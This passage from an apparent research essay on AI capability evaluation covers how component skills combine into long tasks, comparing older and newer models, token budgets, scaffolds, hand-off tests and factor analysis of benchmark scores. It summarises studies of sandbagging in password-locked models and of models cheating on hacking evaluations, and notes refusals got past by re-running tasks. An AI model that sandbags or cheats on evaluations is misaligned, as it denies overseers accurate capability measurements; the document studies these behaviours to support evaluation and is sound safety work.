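| The model succeeds at every step on half of the target networks, and at 80% of steps on the other half | 3% | 50% |
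| Each step succeeds 90% of the time, and the model can retry a failed step once | 3% | 72% |
| 31 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time | 39% | 10% |
| Each step succeeds 98% of the time in a separate test, but earlier mistakes lower this to 90% in the second half of a real run | 52% | 13% |

In the first row, failures are correlated. They cluster on the hard networks, and none occur on the easy ones. Tests run by METR, the independent evaluator, provide evidence of such clustering. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs on METR's tasks, in which a model either always succeeded or always failed in 83 percent of the sets of runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. An evaluator who pools results across targets will therefore tend to underestimate how often a model completes the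 whole task on the easiest targets.

Retries help only if the model notices that a step has failed, can still redo it, and does not make the same mistake again. Older models often repeated their mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR compared transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes than a late-2023 version of GPT-4, which was more prone to repeat unsuccessful actions. Better recovery from mistakes can greatly raise the score on a whole task while first-try scores on its parts stay the same.

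The error in the third row comes from averaging the rates, since multiplying the 32 actual rates gives the right answer. This case matters for tracing skills because improvement on one hard step produces the same sudden jump as steady progress does. If the next model raises the success rate on the hard step from 10 to 80 percent, success on the whole task rises from 10 to 78 percent. The new model has gained a specific ability, and only scores for each step can distinguish this from steady progress.

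The last row causes evaluators the most trouble. A model that has recorded a wrong password or misjudged which machine it is on carries that error into every later step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk of failure accelerated as agents' runs went on, and that performance could collapse within as few as sixteen self-directed steps. Starting the model at each step with the earlier steps already done is useful for finding a skill, but it removes the accumulated errors that would have lowered the score in a full run.

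### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

If failures were equally likely at every moment of a task, evaluators could extrapolate from short tasks to long ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this was roughly true of METR's results. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. Under this rule, each model has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

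If the hypothesis holds, the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of its half-life, and the length for 99 percent success should be about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50 percent success and 15 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, however, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent lengths were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50 percent lengths, while a constant failure rate would make them about 3 times shorter.

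Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of them required, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans did better on the longest tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6 percent at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Humans may be better at repairing earlier errors, though Ord noted that pooling people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

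That caveat also applies to AI. In 2026 Ord dropped the constant-rate hypothesis and concluded that agents' risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao replied that curves of this kind can't show such a decline. Suppose a model has a 1 percent risk of failure per minute on half the tasks and a 10 percent risk on the other half. At the start, the average risk is 5.5 percent. After 30 minutes, the model has failed most of the hard tasks, so the average risk among the surviving runs has fallen to about 1.5 percent, even though the risk on each task stayed constant.

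Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations. When a model succeeds on half the tasks of a certain length, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25 percent of the time if the tasks are all equally hard for it, but 50 percent of the time if it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Zhao applied a more general version of this idea to METR's data. For five frontier models in the first data release, the results contradicted the hypothesis that the average risk of failure stays level or falls during a task. But this finding depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in the second release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The apparent rise in risk may also just mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

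To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the length of the same task, or score errors step by step. Zhao cites Sinha and colleagues' work on long execution as one such experiment. For now, evaluators should be wary of extrapolating from a model's success rate on one-hour tasks to its chance of completing a ten-hour attack.

### Experiments in which the parts were there and the whole was not

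SKILL-MIX, a 2023 test, measures fairly directly how well a model combines skills. The tester randomly picks a topic and *k* language skills, such as a rhetorical device or a kind of reasoning. The model has to write a few sentences on the topic that show all *k* skills, and a second model grades the result. Each skill has its own Wikipedia entry, so the training data almost certainly covered it, but the data can't have covered every combination. GPT-4 could combine five or six skills, while LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, a large open-weight model of the time, struggled with three.

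Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, then asked whether smaller models lacked the skills themselves or the ability to combine them. They trained one copy of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on texts that each showed a single skill, and another on texts that showed one, two or three. The table shows how often each copy earned full marks on the best of three outputs. The third row of figures gives the rates that the product rule would predict from the second copy's 88 percent score on single skills.

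| Version | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 46% | 24% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on single skills | 88% | 27% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| *Product rule, from 88%* | *88%* | *77%* | *68%* | *60%* | *53%* |
| Trained on one, two and three skills | 96% | 65% | 33% | 15% | 6% |

Training a model on single skills nearly doubled its score on them but barely improved its score on combinations. Adding pairs and triples to the training changed the single-skill score much less, but raised the score for three skills from 5 to 33 percent. It also helped with combinations of four and five skills, which the model had never seen in this training, and with skills it had practised only one at a time. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills.

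The product rule is a somewhat unfair benchmark because the skills must fit into a short text, one sentence for two skills and two sentences for three. Mistral-7B, the other model trained, gained more from training on single skills alone, rising from 6 to 20 percent on combinations of three. But for LLaMA the pattern is clear, and it held when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 as the grader. An evaluator who tested only single skills would have seen a large gain in the first round of training, when the combined ability hardly changed, and a small gain in the second, when it rose more than sixfold. Both rounds used worked examples, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning can also teach combination.

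*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could combine skills demonstrated in the prompt. For example, one symbol might mean "replace each word with its opposite" and another "swap the two words", and the question would use both. The prompt contained examples of each operation alone and a few of the two together. Across 12 open-weight models, more examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the simple tasks usually made the models worse at the combined one. They often performed only one of the two operations.

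The models could handle opposites but had trouble identifying that the question had two steps and matching each example to the right one. When Liu and colleagues labelled every example with its step, accuracy rose from 71 to 88 percent for Mistral's 8x7B model and from 58 to 75 percent for a small DeepSeek model, but fell slightly for the smallest Llama 2 model. Better prompting therefore made up for part of what looked like a missing ability to combine skills. None of these were frontier models, so the results are better evidence of how combination can fail than of how often it fails in current systems.

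UK AISI found the same kind of gap in a field with more serious risks. Models released up to October 2025 could find and retrieve the DNA fragments needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, even when the instructions did not name the fragments. But they struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. The finding predates all 2026 models, so it doesn't show that they would struggle too.

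### How single-try scores overstate reliability

In all these experiments, some of the component skills were visibly imperfect, but even skills that look nearly perfect can cause failures in a long chain. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, shows this with 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. The same five averaged 85.8 percent when a group counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants, and 100 percent when one success was enough.

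Most of how component skills combine follows from multiplying their success rates. If four independent answers are each right 97 percent of the time, all four are right only 89 percent of the time. Over 32 steps, a model that succeeds at each step 96 percent of the time has a 27 percent chance of finishing, while one that succeeds 98 percent of the time has a 52 percent chance. Two models that look equally good on the component skills could therefore differ by a factor of two on the full task.

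The questions are not steps in an attack. Kelly and colleagues chose them partly because some model had already failed on them, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Even so, predicting how a model will do on a long task requires knowing how reliably it completes each step, which RepliBench's pass@10 does not measure.

### Testing combination separately

"Combining" may well be just a name for component skills that nobody has listed yet, such as keeping notes, ordering the steps and noticing failures. When an evaluator can name and test such a skill, it belongs on the list. But the evaluator can discover that it is missing only by comparing performance on the component skills with performance on the whole task. Every list, however complete it looks, therefore needs a test of how the skills combine.

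The simplest test of how well a model combines skills is to multiply its success rates on the parts and compare the product with its success rate on full runs. Suppose an older and a newer model both score 95, 90, 92 and 85 percent on four parts, which multiply to 67 percent. The older model finishes 4 of 20 full runs (20 percent) and the newer one finishes 13 (65 percent). The newer model performs about as well as its scores on the parts predict, while the older one falls far short, so the newer model improved at combining the skills.

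The evaluator can then look for where the older model fails by testing neighbouring parts together. The first two should both succeed in about 86 percent of attempts, and a much lower figure would suggest a problem in the handover between them. Some of these tests should start from a state the model produced, including its errors, because a prepared state would hide any trouble it has handling its own mistakes. If a scaffold that keeps notes then raises the older model to 12 successes in 20, ordinary software can provide most of what the model lacked.

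Even a good test of whether skills combine usually covers one model at a time, but *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* demonstrates that the skills may be spread across several models.

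## Testing earlier models on equal terms

To find out which component skills a new model's predecessors already had, an evaluator tests all the models on the same tasks and records the results in a grid of models against skills. Published scores will rarely be comparable enough to fill the grid, because testers obtained them at different times, with different scaffolds and budgets. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about one testing configuration unless it comes with a description of how testers elicited those capabilities.

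### Filling the grid

The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the models and record the exact version of each. The list should include the new model, its immediate predecessor and at least one model old enough to fail most of the tasks, as far as developers still offer them. Versions matter because a model can improve without a new release. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had stronger hacking results than the one the institute tested first.
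2. Fix the tasks and the grading. The tasks for each skill should be hard enough that the newest model fails some and easy enough that the oldest passes some. Whole challenges from *Cybench* (2024), a public set of hacking exercises, have become too easy for this. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a small model specialised in cybersecurity, reports that the strongest models solve more than 80 percent of them when they get three attempts. Its developers therefore scored 171 subtasks instead, with one attempt each, and the best model solved 56 percent.
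3. Fix the scaffold, the token budget and the feedback. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, showed that even the feedback matters. On a test of expert knowledge, the chance to resubmit answers raised success by 25 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not.
4. Run every model on every task several times, and record the number of successes. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as within a model's reach if at least two runs succeeded. This rule screens out lucky successes but also hides weak skills. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would miss the mark 53 percent of the time.
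5. Read the transcripts. Every model that UK AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests attempted it some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions, according to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A run in which the model cheated is not a success, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the skill either, so the evaluator should repeat it.
6. Fill the grid again with the best elicitation each model can use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the level of enhancement that a motivated bad actor would carry out, but concedes that there is no clear point at which to stop. Evaluators should at least spend similar effort on each model and report how much. Old models are likely to get less attention otherwise.

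### Same conditions and best conditions

The grid below gives invented counts of successes in ten attempts. In each cell, the first number comes from using the same scaffold and budget for every model, and the second from the best setup the evaluator could find for that model.

| Component skill | Oldest model | Middle model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness | 3, then 6 | 6, then 8 | 9, then 9 |
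| Taking control of a machine | 0, then 0 | 1, then 7 | 8, then 9 |
| Keeping a record of machines entered | 0, then 8 | 5, then 9 | 9, then 9 |
| Moving to a second network | 0, then 0 | 0, then 1 | 6, then 8 |

When two models are tested under the same conditions, any difference between their results comes from the models or from chance. The first results therefore show how much better the newest model is at using a given set of resources, but not what earlier models could have done with better support. The oldest model never kept a usable record with the common scaffold, but did so eight times once the evaluator gave it note-taking software. Once the middle model had a better setup, taking control of a machine no longer looked nearly new in the newest model. Moving to a second network is the only skill that is still plausibly new, though the middle model did it once.

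The first numbers can support a claim that a new model improved, but claiming that earlier models lacked a skill requires the second, because a single setup in which an earlier model shows the skill would refute that claim.

Common conditions can also favor some models over others. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that a scaffold's effect depends on the model in complex ways. On one benchmark, a scaffold built for the task beat a general one in 9 of 12 runs. A scaffold tuned for the newest model may handicap older ones. Under best conditions, the evaluator's effort also varies between models, so a gap between two models may only show that the evaluator found a good setup for one of them.

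Under equal conditions, newer models usually do better than older ones, but not on every task. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on six benchmarks and found that newer models could solve more tasks on all six. On five, they were also more reliable on the tasks they could solve. Greater reliability on tasks the older model could already solve is evidence that an existing skill has improved, while a newly solved task may point to a new skill. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set. An evaluator therefore can't fill in a missing result by assuming that a later model has every skill an earlier one had.

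### UK AISI's study of multi-step attacks

UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of this kind for long attacks. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which simulate a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Both require a model to chain different skills over a long sequence of actions.

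On the corporate range, with 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each generation outperformed the one before it at the same budget. The best single run at any budget completed 22 of the 32 steps (69 percent). UK AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43 percent). The remaining steps were evidently slower, so the step count overstated the model's progress through the attack.

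Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. This required no technical sophistication from the person running the model. A 59 percent gain would raise an average of 9.8 steps to about 15.6.

Models did much worse on the industrial range. The most recent models tested were the first to complete any steps reliably, and they averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, with a maximum of 3. Those results are now out of date because Mythos Preview has completed both ranges.

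The study supports a comparison across all eighteen months at 10 million tokens, but probably not at 100 million. In a later chart of the corporate range, UK AISI notes that it ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only up to 10 million. The average step count is also weak evidence of which skills improved, because a model that gets stuck at step 10 never attempts steps 11 to 32.

### How a bigger budget can look like a new skill

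Suppose an older model averages 8 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens and gains 4 more with every tenfold increase. Two years later, evaluators usually allow 100 million tokens, and a new model averages 12 steps. The older model would also have averaged 12 with that budget, so the new model's four-step lead over the old published score comes entirely from the larger budget.

Giving every model the same budget causes the opposite error if that budget is too small. UK AISI caps its narrow hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. AISI found that one recent model had an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a human expert about 40 minutes when it was given 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 4 hours when it was given 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than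 older ones, so the trend in task length over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. No model finished the 32-step corporate range with less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator using a smaller budget would have missed that ability.

The solution is to plot success against budget for each model and compare the curves over the range that all the models share. An older model's failures at the last point are weak evidence that it lacks the skill if its curve is still rising there, and stronger evidence if the curve has flattened. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly hit its token limit on Cybench but gained almost nothing from a much larger limit. A flat curve can still be misleading, because time limits or caps on the number of actions can also flatten it, as McFadyen and colleagues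 point out.

Large token budgets are affordable when testing a few models on a small set of tasks. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, running five models ten times on each of 20 tasks would cost about $10,000. Models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

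### How a better scaffold can look like a new skill

UK AISI compared two series of results on SWE-bench, a software engineering test. The first used the strongest model of each period with a minimal scaffold, a simple loop in which the model thinks and acts. The second used the same model with the best scaffold that outside developers had built by then. In late 2024, the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. Historically, even the newest model with a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. An evaluator who tested the old model with the simple loop and the new one with the best scaffold would therefore have credited the model with progress that came from the scaffold. The gap had narrowed by 2025, but UK AISI could not tell whether scaffolds mattered less or the benchmark had become too easy.

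Testing both models with both scaffolds separates the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Suppose the old model scores 20 percent with the old scaffold and 45 percent with the new one, while the new model scores 35 and 60 percent. Comparing only the old model on the old scaffold with the new model on the new scaffold gives a gain of 40 points, but 25 of them come from the scaffold and 15 from the model.

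Scaffolds also change how many tokens a model uses, so evaluators need to hold the token budget fixed when comparing scaffolds. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) tested web agents with added modules for storing skills and memories. Much of the modules' advantage disappeared when a plain agent could use a similar number of tokens to take more actions. Other scaffolds improve results by saving tokens. UK AISI spent two weeks improving its hacking scaffold, which raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

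### The hand-off test

When a model stops partway through a long attack, the grid may not show why. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's corporate range up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such results don't show whether a model lacks the skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan. When an early version of Mythos Preview failed the industrial range, AISI also warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the sections on ordinary IT.

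In a hand-off test, the evaluator supplies the correct output of one step and lets the model attempt everything that follows. Unlike a separate test of one part, a hand-off test continues to the end of the task, so it shows whether the supplied step was the only obstacle.

Take a four-step task and two older models, P and Q. Tested on each step separately, both succeed 18, 0, 17 and 16 times out of 20. Their hand-off results could still differ:

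| Correct output supplied | P finishes, of 20 runs | Q finishes, of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | 16 | 16 |

P lacks only the second step. When given the result of that step, P finishes about as often as its separate scores on steps 3 and 4 predict. Q also lacks the second step, and although it can perform steps 3 and 4 separately, it rarely performs one after the other. If a successor completes the whole task, it needed only one new skill compared with P, but compared with Q it also had to get better at combining skills. Scores on the separate steps would not have shown this difference.

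*Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) applies the same idea to harmless technical questions. A model has to recall the relevant facts, reason from them to a conclusion and write the answer. The researchers tested the model without help, then with the correct facts in the prompt, and then with the correct conclusion. Recall was a bottleneck if adding the facts greatly improved the answers, and reasoning was a bottleneck if adding the conclusion did.

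The supplied output must not reveal more than the step would have produced. If the evaluator gives the model a password and says which machine it opens, part of the next step is already done. Even the password alone hints that the next step is to use it. *Cybench* lets testers measure the effect of such guidance by running each challenge with and without a sequence of smaller questions that leads to the same final answer. A model that succeeds only with the questions may have the technical skills but fail to identify what to look for next.

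### What a zero can mean

A model that fails every attempt in the grid may still have a success rate well above zero. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate compatible with the result |
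|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

When a model fails all *n* attempts at a task, 3 divided by *n* is a good approximation of the 95% upper bound on its success rate, provided *n* is more than about 20. UK AISI usually repeats each task ten times, which is enough to follow trends across many tasks. But ten failures on a single task don't rule out a model that succeeds a quarter of the time.

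Small differences between models are also weak evidence. Suppose the old model succeeds 0 times in 10 and the new one 3 times in 10. If the two were equally good, all three successes would come from the new model by chance about 10 percent of the time. With 5 successes to 0, that chance drops below 2 percent. Evaluators should add attempts wherever the claim that a skill is new relies on an older model scoring zero, but they needn't run every cell a hundred times.

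The attempts also need to cover enough different tasks. METR's repeated runs of a task tend to all succeed or all fail, so a hundred failures on one task show that the model can't do that task but reveal little about similar ones. Ten failures on each of ten tasks are better evidence, but still weaker than a hundred independent failures. In the extreme case, where a model always solves a task or never does, those hundred runs contain only ten independent results. The upper limit on the share of such tasks that the model can solve is then 26 percent, compared with 3 percent for a hundred independent failures.

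### False absences

The formula accounts only for failures due to chance. If a model has the skill but fails for some other reason, more attempts will make it seem more certain that the model lacks the skill.

Refusals are the easiest cause to spot. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating those tasks a few times. Refused runs should not count as attempts. If a model refuses four runs out of ten and fails the other six, the upper limit on its success rate is 39 percent, not the 26 percent you would get by counting the refusals as failures.

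Tests can also miss a skill when subtasks are skipped, as in RepliBench, or when tools are missing. Sometimes the test is broken. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that agents often ran into bugs in the scaffold or the benchmark, and a configuration error once made a UK AISI hacking task impossible. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, though UK AISI found no model reasoning openly about doing so in more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests.

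As a precaution, evaluators can include a very easy task that uses the same tools and environment. If an old model fails that task too, they should check the setup before recording that the model lacks the skill.

### Fine-tuning as a check

If an older model fails even with good prompts and tools, evaluators can train it briefly on correct examples. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls this kind of fine-tuning the most widely adopted way to recover hidden capability. But a model that succeeds afterwards may have learned the skill from the examples rather than having had it all along.

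In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested the method on models whose hidden skills they knew. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the skill without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. When testers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning often recovered the skill.

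Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations recovered less of a model's capability than fine-tuning on good ones, no matter how many the testers used. This is a problem when testing skills that no human can demonstrate well. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that fine-tuning does not measure what a model could gain from tools or a scaffold, so evaluators need to test those separately.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, two of which hid some of their abilities, and a second team had to identify which ones did. The second team classified one of the five correctly without training the models and two with training. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the tested task did fully restore both models' hidden performance, but the second team ran out of time to try this on the task where one of them was underperforming.

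However, fine-tuning also improved models with no hidden abilities. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. A model trained to hide its skill at hacking exercises gained about 35 points from fine-tuning but only 13 from being given its password, so most of the fine-tuning gain did not come from recovering the hidden ability. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100 percent after seeing one winning game, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that deliberately underperform without having been trained to.

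A method that leaves the trained parameters unchanged gives better evidence that the skill was already there. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) altered a signal inside eleven password-locked models and recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning does. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the signal. But the signal differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, so what works on a laboratory model may not work on one with an unknown history.

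To help tell whether fine-tuning taught an older model a skill or brought out one it already had, evaluators can fine-tune a control model that almost certainly lacks the skill on the same few demonstrations, then test both models on tasks that don't resemble the demonstrations. If the older model rises from 0 to 12 successes in 20 while the control stays at 0, the older model probably had most of the skill already. If both rise, the training may have taught it.

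Outside evaluators often can't run this check on closed models. UK AISI says it frequently has no access to fine-tuning and may underestimate models partly for this reason. Open-weight models don't have this problem, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list deliberate retraining for harm among the tests researchers should prioritise for these models. A grid covering both kinds of model may therefore have fine-tuned results for only some of them, and the evaluator should mark the rest as untested rather than zero.

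## Looking for prerequisites in the scores of many models

Filling each cell of a grid costs money, but researchers have already published scores for thousands of models on public tests. An evaluator can search these scores for prerequisites without running or training any models. If every model that passes a hard test also passes an easier one, the hard test may require the skill that the easier one measures. Published scores are rarely measured under the same conditions, and some are inflated because the test questions leaked into training data, so the search is better for choosing what to test in a grid than for replacing the grid.

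### Why an easier test looks like a prerequisite

Suppose 30 models have taken two tests. In test A, a model must fix a short program, and in test C, it must carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. Eighteen models pass A. Six pass C, and all six also pass A.

| | Pass C | Fail C |
|---|---|---|
| Pass A | 6 | 12 |
| Fail A | 0 | 12 |

If the tests were unrelated, the six models that pass C would be a random six of the 30. The chance that all six also pass A would be

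18/30 × 17/29 × 16/28 × 15/27 × 14/26 × 13/25 ≈ 0.03

General ability could explain this result even though chance would produce it only 3 percent of the time, so the result doesn't show that attacking a network requires the skill in test A. Larger and newer models tend to do better on almost everything. If a single general ability ordered all 30 models from weakest to strongest, the top 18 would pass A and the top six would pass C. The table would then look the same even if A were a history exam that 18 models pass.

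The remedy is a comparison test, D, that is as easy as A but has no plausible role in the attack, such as the history exam. If all six models that pass C also pass D, the result for A is not evidence of anything beyond general ability. If only four of them pass D, A is more closely linked to C than D is, but the difference comes from only two models. Even if A and D were equally related to C, two models that each passed only one of these tests would both pass A a quarter of the time.

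More comparison tests make the evidence stronger. Suppose the evaluator finds 20 unrelated tests that about 18 models pass, and each has at least one exception, meaning a model that passes C but fails that test. If A were just another test of this kind, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of being the only one without an exception. The comparison tests have to be about as easy as A, because easier tests have fewer exceptions. If 27 of the 30 models pass a test, all six models that pass C would pass it half the time by chance alone.

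Another option is to compare only models of similar general ability. Suppose ten models have about the same average on other tests. Five of them pass A. Four pass C, and all four also pass A. This would happen by chance 2 percent of the time, and general ability can't explain it, because the ten models hardly differ in general ability. A third skill could still explain it, if the same training taught both that skill and A.

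Related models also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the six successful models are versions of only two, they are closer to two independent cases than six. Two models picked at random from the 30 would both pass A 35 percent of the time.

A prerequisite is much easier to refute than to establish. One model that passes C and fails A is enough to refute the claim that C requires A, once the evaluator has retested the model on A to rule out a false absence. Tables of scores are therefore more useful for removing candidates from a list of precursors than for adding them.

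### From a table of scores to a few factors

How much of the variation in scores comes from general ability is something researchers can estimate with factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence. It works as follows:

1. Put the models in rows and the tests in columns. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of tests is correlated across the models.
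3. Find a small number of hidden quantities, called latent factors, that would reproduce those correlations. Each test has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor.
4. Choose how many factors to keep. More factors always fit better, but the later ones mostly describe noise.
5. Rotate the factors, which means redefining them as mixtures of one another, until each test loads mainly on one or two. Rotation doesn't change how well the factors fit the data.
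6. Name each factor after the tests with the highest loadings, and calculate each model's score on it.

In the simplest version, a model's score on a test is a weighted sum of the model's levels on the factors, plus a remainder specific to that test. The weights are the test's loadings. If two tests load 0.9 and 0.8 on one shared factor and on nothing else, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The factor accounts for 0.9², or 81 percent, of the variance in the first test's scores.

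In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82 percent of the variance. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced similar factors, but the three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual statistics.

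The reasoning factor also depended heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. Both scored more than three standard deviations above the average on it, while no other model scored much above one. They account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the published reasoning scores, so the factor may mostly describe how InstructGPT differed from the other models available in 2022.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, had a larger table, with 60 models and 44 tasks, and found eight factors. These are five of them, with the tasks that load most strongly on each:

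| Factor | Highest loadings |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | Spotting duplicate questions (0.86), spotting paraphrases (0.85) |
| Long documents | Conversation about a passage (0.88), summarising news (0.86) |
| Specialist knowledge | Yes-or-no questions (0.84), medical exam questions (0.80) |
| Graduate-level reasoning | Difficult science questions (0.68), synthetic reasoning puzzles (0.42) |
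| Social and ethical judgment | Recognising toxic comments (0.38), general knowledge exam (0.33) |

The factors were fairly stable. When Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30 percent of the models, all eight reappeared, rotated by less than 14 degrees. But some are weak. The social judgment factor's highest loading is 0.38, so it explains only 14 percent of the variance in its strongest task. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the one correct number, and a different set of tasks could produce different factors.

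Factors are also a poor substitute for a list of component skills. Factor analysis uses only differences between models, so it will miss a skill that every model in the table has, even if the dangerous capability requires it. A skill that only the newest model has may be left in the variation that the factors don't explain. Factors can also reflect difficulty, so the easier-test trap can arise with these 44 tests just as it does with two. For instance, a paraphrase test and a test on legal contracts load on the same factor, and Maimon and colleagues suggest this is because both are relatively easy.

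Maimon and colleagues also use the factors to estimate a new model's scores on all 44 tasks from its results on 12. An evaluator could fill gaps in a grid this way, but the estimates depend on the new model following the pattern of the old ones. They would be least reliable for a model with an unusual skill, which is the most important case to catch in a lineage analysis.

### What a single number misses

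Many researchers use a simpler relative of factor analysis called principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variance in the benchmark data. All its weights were positive, so it looks like general ability.

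The second component, which was only borderline significant, had positive weights for tasks in which models act as agents and negative weights for vision and very difficult mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence that developers' priorities, and not just one underlying ability, shape the scores.

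Scores might rise together because a single ability drives them all, or because developers work on many separate abilities at once. Epoch AI points out that the scores would look much the same either way. If developers improve coding and hacking at the same time, their scores will be strongly correlated even if neither is a prerequisite for the other.

Two models with matching overall scores can also differ considerably in their skills. Maimon and colleagues compared two models with nearly equal ratings, 1322 and 1316, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The two models had substantially different strengths on the eight factors. For the same reason, a low overall score doesn't show that an older model lacks a particular skill.

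### Predicting a composite score from simpler tests

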